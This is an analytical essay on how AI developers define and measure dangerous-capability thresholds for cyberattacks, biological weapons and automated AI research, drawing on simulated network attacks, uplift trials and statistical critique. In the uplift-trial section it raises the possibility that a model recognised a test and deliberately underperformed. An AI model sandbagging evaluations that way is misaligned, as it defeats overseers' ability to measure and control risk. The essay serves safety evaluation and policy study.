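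In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 increased the expected harm. It appeared to reduce harm in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. One explanation given is that the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Another is that the reduction is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the very high values that had been raising the average.

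The calculation also treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as independent. If attacks were twice as likely to succeed as expected, more criminals would presumably attempt them. If the number of attackers also doubled, the harm would be four times what was expected, and the model probably underestimates the chance of that combination. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The method is still useful because a critic can identify and replace an individual estimate that seems wrong.

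### The expected-harm formula

Anterola and colleagues put the same structure into a formula. For each type of attack *j*, the expected yearly harm is

E[*H*ⱼ] = *N*ⱼ × *P*ⱼ × *h*ⱼ

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm done by a success. To find what a model adds, they subtract the harm without AI from the harm with it and sum the differences over all types of attack.

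An attack with several necessary stages succeeds only if every stage does. *P* is therefore the product of the stage probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stages have succeeded:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

For an attack that takes over a company's network, they borrow values from the ransomware scenario. They treat the first stage as certain, so the attacker's chance of success is the product of the remaining stages' probabilities, 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 0.084. A model's effect depends heavily on which stage it helps with. Raising the 0.50 to 1 would double the attacker's chance, while raising the 0.90 to 1 would increase it by only a ninth.

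The calculation changes when attackers can choose between routes at a stage, because they fail there only if every route fails. If two independent routes each work 40% of the time, the chance of getting through is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. Blocking one route lowers that chance only to 40%.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues treat this rate of 0.60 and the figure of 0.084 as estimates of the same chance, and do not resolve the sevenfold gap between them. Part of the gap arises because the model starts the simulation with access to the network, whereas 0.084 is a product that includes a 60% chance of getting in. Without that stage, the product rises to about 0.14, still less than a quarter of 0.60. The lack of defenders in the simulation probably explains some of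 the rest. The harm calculation uses 0.60.

### From $67.9 billion to a 1.5% exposure limit

The calculation starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divide this total among ten types of attack. For password phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 lost per success, which comes to $80 billion.

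They then assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 20% more phishing attempts, and that 12% of the added attempts would succeed. The added harm would be 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. The same calculation for all ten types gives a total of about $67.9 billion a year.

To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what public access gives them. This limit falls as the estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses rises. It is about 7.4% if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year and about 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion.

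Only the worldwide total and the result of the simulated attack come from outside evidence. Anterola and colleagues chose the rest themselves: the division into ten types, the growth in attempts, most of the success rates, and the amount by which each release condition reduces exposure. They set the values for the ten types to add up to $500 billion, and they describe all of these inputs as illustrative. Their estimate for access limited to vetted customers is $0.32 billion a year, below the $1 billion threshold. If such access let through a little over three times as much misuse as they guessed, the estimate would exceed that threshold.

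The $67.9 billion also counts only the harm from extra attacks. Existing criminals could use the model too, and the general formula would include their improved success rate. If everyone behind the existing phishing attempts also reached a 12% success rate, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. Applying the same assumption to the six more common types of attack gives a total of about $164 billion. Defenders' use of AI would lower the total, but the calculation leaves it out. Anterola and colleagues find that if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from low-skilled attackers, about $18 billion would remain.

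A more serious problem with the $1 billion comparison is that California's legal figure concerns property damage from a single incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. The worldwide estimate behind that total also includes spending on defence. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a reference point.

In their inputs, only two of the ten attack types, attacks on critical infrastructure and national-scale compromises, have an average loss above $1 billion per successful attack. The assumptions for these two types imply about 0.0026 additional successful attacks a year, or one every 380 years. This figure is extremely uncertain and leaves out unusually costly cases of the other eight types. But it shows that high total yearly losses don't necessarily mean a high chance of a single catastrophe. A company would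 focus on the most skilled attackers to prevent a catastrophe, but on ordinary fraud to reduce total losses.

The trigger's position doesn't follow from the formula, either. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model unable to complete the simulated attack even once would still add about $49.9 billion a year under public access. If $1 billion were really the limit, that weaker model would need strong safeguards too. They therefore justify their trigger separately, as a sign that models have gained a new ability, and say that it would stand even if the dollar figures changed.

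### A simulated attack as the trigger

The proposed trigger uses The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range mentioned earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built the range as a simulated network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete the attack. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the aim as stealing sensitive data from a protected database, with the steps grouped into nine milestones.

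Under the proposal, a developer must strengthen its safeguards if a model completes all 32 steps at least once within a preset number of attempts. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The tester must also fix the software through which the model issues commands. These conditions are necessary because models get further with more computing power. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might succeed at 300 million, and a wealthy attacker could exceed the tester's limit.

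They prefer "any completion" to a pass mark such as 5% because no model released before 2026 had completed the attack, and because a specific percentage would need its own justification. Both reasons are reasonable, but the simulation does less well on the three tests for an indicator than they suggest. It is clearly relevant to the risk. For validation, they ask for independent replication, which they admit nobody outside AISI has yet provided.

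They call it unsaturated because the best average was 22 of 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives that figure for an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The later version completed the whole attack twice as often.

The simulated network is also easier to attack than most real ones. AISI notes that it has no active defenders and that the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. A completion shows that a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once it is inside, but not that it can defeat the "reasonably hardened targets" in OpenAI's definition of High. The trigger could also miss a model that cannot carry out a long attack but meets the other half of that definition by finding valuable software flaws.

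### Why one success is enough

Anterola and colleagues didn't want a single lucky attempt to decide the result, so they proposed that the trigger should apply only if the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero. They use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the completion rates reasonably compatible with the observed count. For 2 completions in 10 attempts, it runs from about 0.03 to 0.56.

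This safeguard has no effect. The lower end of the interval is the rate at which a result at least as good as the one observed would have a 2.5% chance. For one success in *n* attempts, it is the value of *p* that solves

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.975^(1/*n*)

That value is above zero for any *n*. It is about 0.0025 for one success in 10 and about 0.000025 for one in 1,000. The rule therefore applies after a single success, as it would without the interval.

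One genuine success proves that a model's success rate isn't zero. But models with very different success rates meet that standard, and the number of attempts affects which of them the test catches. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. One that succeeds 10% of the time will still fail to trigger it in about 35% of ten-attempt tests. If each company can choose its own number of attempts, a company that wants to avoid the trigger has a reason to choose a small one.

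Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed a higher rate, such as 5%, would guard against luck. Two successes in 10 would then not be enough, but three would, because the interval would start at about 7%. However, this protects the developer from a false alarm and does nothing for the public if the test misses a dangerous model. As with ten system-years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound after zero successes in 10 attempts is still about 26%. Anterola and colleagues list the rates of several earlier models as below 5% based on 10 or 15 failed attempts, which are too few to support that figure. AISI had given at least one of these models, Claude Opus 4.5, only five attempts at the full budget. That model averaged about 11 of 32 steps, so it was probably far from finishing, but the completion count alone doesn't prove it.

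A tester needs 59 attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 5% of the time. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at the full budget cost about $85, so 59 would cost roughly $5,000. Attempts with newer models may cost more, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford an even larger test.

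### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues compare two releases from April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme for selected users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack, but it activated no part of the company's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold. The proposed trigger would have required both companies to act.

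The difference between the models depends on which reports one uses. In April, AISI found that Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* covered AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 had also completed it, and the first published count for GPT-5.5 was 2 of 10. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave new counts for both models. The increase for Mythos Preview came from a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in its development. AISI did not explain why GPT-5.5's count changed.

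| Model | First count | May 2026 count | 95% interval for the May count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 (newer version) | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Anterola and colleagues compare GPT-5.5's first count, 2, with Mythos Preview's second, 6, and conclude that Mythos Preview was substantially better. The May counts were 3 for GPT-5.5 and 6 for Mythos Preview. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear more than a third of the time (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.37). Mythos Preview may well have been the stronger model, but ten attempts each are too few to establish that. The Decoder reports that the gap between the two on AISI's separate hacking exercises was within the margin of error.

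A company that tested only the first checkpoint would have underestimated the later model, so a trigger should apply to every substantially improved version, not just to each new product name.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. The article also reports the sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Anthropic had made no commitment in advance, so outsiders could see what it chose to do but had no promise to compare it with.

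OpenAI's commitment wasn't tied to the simulation either. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the first completions coincided with OpenAI recognising an important threshold. But OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 as a precaution, according to the model's system card, and that model never completed the attack in the results Anterola and colleagues compile. At least in that case, OpenAI's unmeasured wording led it to act earlier than the measured trigger would have required. This is consistent with using the trigger as a common minimum that companies are free to exceed, but it is a reason not to let the trigger replace stricter judgements.

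### Astra and the Critical level

In August 2026, before releasing Astra as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model's preliminary evaluations were strong enough that "we cannot rule out the critical capability level". Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI had not yet classified the model at that level. OpenAI still paused activities involving Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, and it planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before deployment.

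"Cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe, as does the stricter of the two stopping rules for the uplift trial described earlier. But OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which tests, or how many failed attempts, would be enough to rule out Critical.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. Help Net Security reports that the August announcement cited significant advances in coding and cybersecurity as grounds for concern, but its article gives no scores, targets or pass marks. An outsider checking the move from "cannot rule out" to Critical would need to know which protected systems Astra attacked, how well defended they were, how many previously unknown flaws it found and how much help people gave it. OpenAI could reveal most of this as counts and categories, without describing the flaws.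 The definition also requires success in "many" systems, so readers can't tell whether a result qualifies until OpenAI says how many that is.

### Whether the trigger still separates models

A trigger based on one completed attack is either met or not. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI classed as High, has already met it, and Astra, which OpenAI placed a level higher, presumably would too, so the trigger can't distinguish between them. The same will be true of almost any new model more capable than GPT-5.5. The trigger can still show that a company should have safeguards, but not when those safeguards need to become stronger.

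The problem extends beyond this simulation. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench as one of their two indicators in 2025, partly because it was unsaturated. GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of its tasks in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 60% in 2025. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the best score at about 93% and excluded the benchmark. A risk model built on Cybench is almost useless for estimating the risk from the next generation of AI models, because the experts' estimates stop at a model that can solve every task.

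AISI's shorter hacking tasks have reached a similar limit. AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task, partly because without the cap the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate how long a task they can manage. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

Two of the tests for a good indicator therefore conflict. Researchers need time to use a benchmark and confirm that it measures something important, and by then the best models may have solved it. Because no single benchmark avoids this problem, a company needs a supply of harder benchmarks and a rule for moving to the next one before the current one stops distinguishing between models.

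Anterola and colleagues propose higher triggers for autonomous discovery of software flaws and for attacks on hardened targets. For discovery, they suggest CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, and give a best success rate of about 20%. That figure comes from a 2025 paper, and they also report that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset in OpenAI's own test setup. The two results aren't directly comparable, but the benchmark may be closer to saturation than its "unsaturated" label implies. They give no pass mark for this trigger. For attacks on hardened targets, AISI plans simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions, which would come much closer to the wording of OpenAI's Critical level.

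The existing trigger is still more informative for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest such model it had tested, got about as far in the simulated attack as Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far. Across its cyber tests, AISI estimated that these models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. If that gap held, an open-weight model would complete the attack between August and November 2026, although AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jump made in April. Developers of open-weight models have to run the test before release, because they can't withdraw the weights or restore safeguards that users have removed.

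## Biological and chemical weapons thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use more similar wording for their biological and chemical weapons thresholds than for their cyberattack thresholds. Each company's lower threshold covers a model that helps people with limited skill or means make a known type of weapon. But nobody has built an equivalent of the simulated network attack for these weapons, so there is no agreed test result that would show outsiders that a model has crossed a threshold.

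### How the lower thresholds compare

Under the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain biological or chemical weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's High level requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create a known threat. Google DeepMind's threshold requires uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale".

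Anterola and colleagues think these lower thresholds have much the same general meaning, but in some cases a model would meet one and not another. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the attacker by skill, while DeepMind describes the attacker by resources. A trained biologist with no money would fit only DeepMind's description, and a wealthy amateur might fit only Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The companies also differ on how far the attacker must get. A model that helped a novice make a weapon but not use it could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. DeepMind's threshold would also depend on how many people tried and how much harm they did.

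None of the three companies says how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that a single test was unlikely to settle whether a model had crossed the threshold, and that nobody yet knew which combination of evidence would. Anthropic has since stopped naming the deciding tests in its policy and now asks for "a compelling argument that there is no significant increase in likelihood" of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, published the same month as that version of the policy, Anthropic said of CB-1 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

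Anthropic sets cutoff scores for individual tests. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 distinguishes between "rule-out" tests, where a low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and "rule-in" tests, where a high score suggests that it has one. On two sets of long virology tasks, a score below 50% would rule out the lower threshold and a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in. Opus 4.5 scored about 85% and 91% with up to five attempts. The chief executive and another senior officer make the final decision after considering all the evidence, even when a test gives a rule-in result. Testers could therefore agree on every score without knowing what Anthropic would conclude.

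Tests for chemical weapons are even scarcer, and almost all published measurements concern biology. According to the same system card, Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own and relied on outside partners and on monitoring how people used the model.

### The missing base rate

A base rate is how often something happens before the change under study. For ransomware, researchers can start from thousands of recent attacks. Anterola and colleagues conclude that researchers can't observe the attempts, success rates and casualties of sophisticated biological attacks in this way.

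The few real cases differ too much to average. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 13 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, after its attempts to use biological agents had failed. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. Older cases are even harder to use. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a British commander's plan to infect Native Americans with smallpox in 1763. About a hundred people in the area died that year, but it is unclear how many died because of the plan rather than other outbreaks.

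Because mass-casualty biological attacks are rare, their absence is weak evidence about an AI model's risk, and waiting for more data would not help much. If AI doubled the yearly chance of such an attack from 1% to 2%, the chance of a decade without one would fall only from 90% to 82%.

AI might also change how many people attempt biological attacks. David Manheim, a researcher, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Transformer adds that the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries that many people would attempt one if it were easy. If he is right, past attempts are a poor guide to future ones, because they were made when such attacks were hard to carry out.

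Researchers therefore rely on structured expert elicitation, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks. Elicitation shows how much experts disagree, but there is no record of biological attacks that could show which of them is right. Anterola and colleagues have not found a published biological exercise with all four properties they want: it covers every stage, estimates each one separately, compares the estimates with a stated baseline, and has support across companies.

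### Studies of attack planning

Human studies measure uplift directly, but only on a substitute for the real task. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a study in which teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to Anterola and colleagues, RAND found no statistically significant difference in the viability of the plans. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from 2023 and the teams only had to produce a plan.

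Anthropic has run two kinds of trial that also ended with a written plan, one of which concerned the lower threshold. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes this trial, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no uplift trials at the six other companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

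The better-known figures of 1.82 and 1.97 come from a trial for Anthropic's upper threshold, in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote a detailed plan for a difficult virology task. Before the trial, Anthropic had said that either an average score more than twice the control group's or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 would be an important signal. Each control average below is the corresponding score divided by the published uplift.

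| Model | Time allowed | Average score with the model | Control average | Uplift | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not stated | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 times | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 times | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 times | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 would have reached the 2-times mark if the control group had averaged 0.334 instead of 0.339. In a group of ten, one person scoring 0.05 lower would have made that difference. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and that Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.82 and 1.97 may be due to chance. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. That difference could also be due to chance, or Opus 4.6 may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

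A ratio also depends on how well the control group does. If the maximum score is 1, a control group that averages above 0.5 makes a doubling impossible, however good the model is. More time also helps the control group, so a longer and more realistic trial could make the same model look less dangerous. Counting critical failures avoids this problem, and on that measure Opus 4.5 was further from the threshold.

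Anthropic considers both marks very conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a plan and a good written plan may not work in a laboratory. The trials can show that models are getting better at helping experts write plans, but not whether a novice could carry one out.

### The randomised laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether novices could do the practical work. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 had access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had the internet without AI. The companies' safety classifiers, which filter dangerous requests, were off.

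Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the skills needed to produce a virus. They had no instructions beyond the goal of each task, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

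The AI group did better on some other measures. About 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

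Whether the trial by Hong and colleagues is reassuring depends on how a threshold defines uplift. The difference between the completion rates has a 95% interval from about 10 percentage points lower to 7 points higher. Under the hypothetical promise described earlier, the company would not have had to act, because the trial ruled out a rise of 10 points. It would have had to act on the same data if the promise had required ruling out a doubling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had.

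The trial was too small because almost everyone had expected more people to succeed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and subject experts and practised forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%. The survey's forecast for the AI group was five times the actual rate, too large a gap to blame on chance. The predicted ratio of 2.25 between the two groups could still be right, since it falls within the trial's interval. But expert estimates of novice uplift can rarely be checked against an outcome, and the missed forecast here is a reason to doubt the probabilities that experts give for stages nobody can test.

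The result is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong" (Hindustan Times, *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*). Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a similar conclusion from the participants' transcripts and report that 2026 models give more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of what limited uplift in the trial, a repeat with 2026 models might show more, but nobody has published one.

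The other possible explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill usually learned by doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the work done. But *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on this barrier, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the control group grew cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher.

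The trial could have overstated the danger because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials, hide their work or combine the tasks into one project. It could also have understated the danger because they had only four hours of training with AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

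### Why no indicator does the whole job

An indicator is usable as a trigger only if the best models haven't yet reached its maximum score, several companies accept it, and it covers the path from planning to harm. Anterola and colleagues compared seven candidate indicators and found none that met all three conditions.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use, comes close on the first two. Its 322 questions are about fixing failed experiments. According to Hindustan Times, leading experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI help scored 28%, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The low score for assisted novices, who may have used older models, suggests that a model's knowledge doesn't automatically pass to its user. The test also covers only one part of the path. Models can still improve, but they passed the expert average long ago,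 so Anterola and colleagues would treat a high score as a precondition for a trigger rather than the trigger itself.

Even when evaluators use the same test, they can report different scores for the same model. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5 at about 38% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while Anthropic reported 48%, so the model would exceed a 45% threshold by Anthropic's figure but not by the other. Anthropic tested several versions of the model, including ones without safety training, and published the highest score, which may explain the gap.

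The other candidates fail for different reasons. Models score almost the maximum on the written questions about planning. Newer tests of laboratory problem-solving and biological design leave more room for scores to rise, but generally only one company uses each of them. Anterola and colleagues consider Anthropic's uplift trials the most relevant and describe them as covering nearly the whole path. That description seems too generous, because the trials end with a written plan. No other company runs these trials, and outsiders can't repeat them.

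Some of these weaknesses come from the subject. An automated test breaks a long project into short questions, and a trial with people must stop well before anything dangerous. None of the seven candidates tests the final stages, when an attacker would release a weapon, and a detailed public test of those stages could help an attacker. Cyber researchers can avoid this problem by simulating the whole attack on computers that nobody depends on.

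### What to measure next

Anterola and colleagues describe what a biological trigger would look like and which measurements it needs, but they don't propose one that a company could use today. Experts would estimate how much a model improves an attacker's chance of success at each stage, and computer simulations would combine their estimates, as in the cyber risk model. The trigger would apply if the attacker's overall chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulations, meaning that a tenth or more of them showed at least a doubling.

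They would count only improvements at the stages that are hardest in practice, such as obtaining materials and doing the physical work. They argue that better planning barely changes the overall chance of success while those stages remain difficult, which is true in absolute terms. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning correctly, a 10% chance of obtaining what is needed and a 2% chance of completing the rest. The overall chance is 0.1%, and perfect planning would raise it to only 0.2%.

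But that is a doubling, and the proposed trigger measures the ratio. There may still be good reasons to ignore planning scores. For example, a determined attacker might find the same information without AI, in which case a model's high score would not mean a real improvement. Anterola and colleagues would need to make that argument separately, or base the trigger on the absolute chance instead.

Using the 90th percentile also makes the trigger sensitive to uncertainty. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 for a typical task has a wide range, and a lognormal curve fitted to that range has a 90th percentile of about 2.1. If a full risk model produced the same distribution, the trigger would apply even though the trial found no significant effect. That may be sensible, since it gives a company a reason to pay for larger studies. But a company could also avoid the trigger by choosing overconfident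 experts who give narrow ranges, so someone independent would have to choose the panel.

Anterola and colleagues want the panel to include biological-weapons experts and biodefence practitioners as well as biosecurity experts. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on such methods for the EU's AI Act. Britain has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies could run a shared trial there, but the lab is also meant to speed up medical research, and OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to pay for a lab that might evaluate their own models.

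Anterola and colleagues intend their trigger for attacks with mass casualties, but California's definition of catastrophe starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even a finished trigger could therefore miss a model that makes a smaller attack much more likely, including one that meets California's definition.

### Treating a model as if it had crossed

Without such a trigger, companies deciding whether to release a model have often treated it as if it had reached the threshold. Anthropic did this first, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It released the model with the stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help described in its lower threshold, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). Three months later OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, saying that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached High. Hindustan Times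 reports that Google also increased its precautions in 2025, although Google DeepMind judged in November that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold.

This practice makes sense when one kind of error does far more harm than the other. Unneeded safeguards cost money and annoy some legitimate biologists, while missing safeguards could contribute to many deaths. The practice also helps because evidence arrives slowly, and a company that waited for proof would always be acting on old results. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by then the companies had released stronger models.

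This gives outsiders little to check. A company that says "We can't rule it out" is describing its own state of knowledge. Someone who tested the model and found no uplift could not prove the company wrong, because the company never said which result would have ruled it out. If a rival makes no such designation, outsiders can't tell whether its model is weaker or whether it requires less evidence to rule out the risk.

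The CB-1 designation also no longer distinguishes between models with very different abilities. It began as a provisional judgement about one model, but Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July 2026, and the company's Transparency Hub lists the same status for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Any further decision depends on the upper threshold, CB-2, which concerns help to teams that already have expertise.

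For CB-2, Anthropic must instead show that a model remains below the threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company acknowledged in the Opus 4.7 system card that "many models already" gave significant help to such teams if CB-2 was read literally. It said this reading didn't match the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* reports that the threshold now requires a model to "functionally substitute" for expertise rather than just help.

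The new wording may well describe the danger better. But Anthropic changed it after conceding that models met the old wording, so readers can't easily tell whether the change corrected the threshold or weakened it. This would have been clearer if Anthropic had set a pass mark in advance, because it would have had to explain why a particular result no longer mattered.

The new threshold still depends on judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) agrees with Anthropic that the model probably falls below CB-2. But it objects that the conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of the evidence, although the company had shared a similar version of the model with third parties for other risks.

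When a company, as a precaution, treats a model as having crossed a threshold, it could make that designation easier to check by publishing the result that would lead it to reverse the decision, such as an independent trial of a stated size that ruled out more than a 5-point rise in novices' success. It could also say which result would lead it to strengthen the safeguards again. Anthropic came close to this when it set the 2-times mark before its virology trial, but it described a result above the mark only as an important signal and didn't commit to any action.

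## Thresholds for automated AI research and loss of control

The expected-harm formula suits cyberattacks and, with much more guesswork, biological weapons. It doesn't suit AI systems that take over the work of building better AI systems, because faster research causes harm only indirectly. Anterola and colleagues argue that if new models arrived faster, defences against other threats might fall behind, and researchers might understand the models less well, which would raise the risk of losing control of them. They think nobody can yet model the paths from automated research to harm, because nothing like it has happened before.

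Loss of control doesn't fit the formula either, because it involves no attackers to count and the chance of a catastrophe depends on what an AI system would do in situations it hasn't yet faced. Companies therefore judge automated research by how fast AI is improving, and loss of control by how models behave in tests.

### How the companies define faster progress

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it causes a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks. OpenAI calls this speedup a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than human scientists.

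The threshold in Anthropic's April 2026 policy has two conditions. The company must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the effective scale of training grows 9-fold, so two years' progress in one would mean roughly 81-fold growth. Anthropic notes that doubling its researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

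Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold covers a model that developers have used to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It gives no number for this acceleration.

The companies also compare progress with different baselines. OpenAI uses 2024. Up to version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic used 2018 to 2024, but it now compares progress with a world in which AI contributed little to research. Nobody can observe that world, and estimating it will get harder the longer researchers work with AI. OpenAI's fixed year avoids this problem, but OpenAI itself decides what counts as a generation.

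### Five times the trend for three months

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for all three companies. A model would cross it by making AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

They would measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index remains useful as long as some of its benchmarks are unsaturated, and its creators found that its slope over time depends little on which benchmarks they include. A reliable slope matters more here than an exact measure of ability, because the threshold concerns only the rate of change.

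They would set the trend by fitting a line to each company's scores over a fixed period, either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. The line's slope is the normal rate, *r*₀. If the period moved forward each year, a steady acceleration would raise the trend along with the scores, and the test might never detect a break.

To detect a break, they compare a company's latest leading model with an earlier one:

*r* = (*C*new − *C*old) / (*t*new − *t*old)

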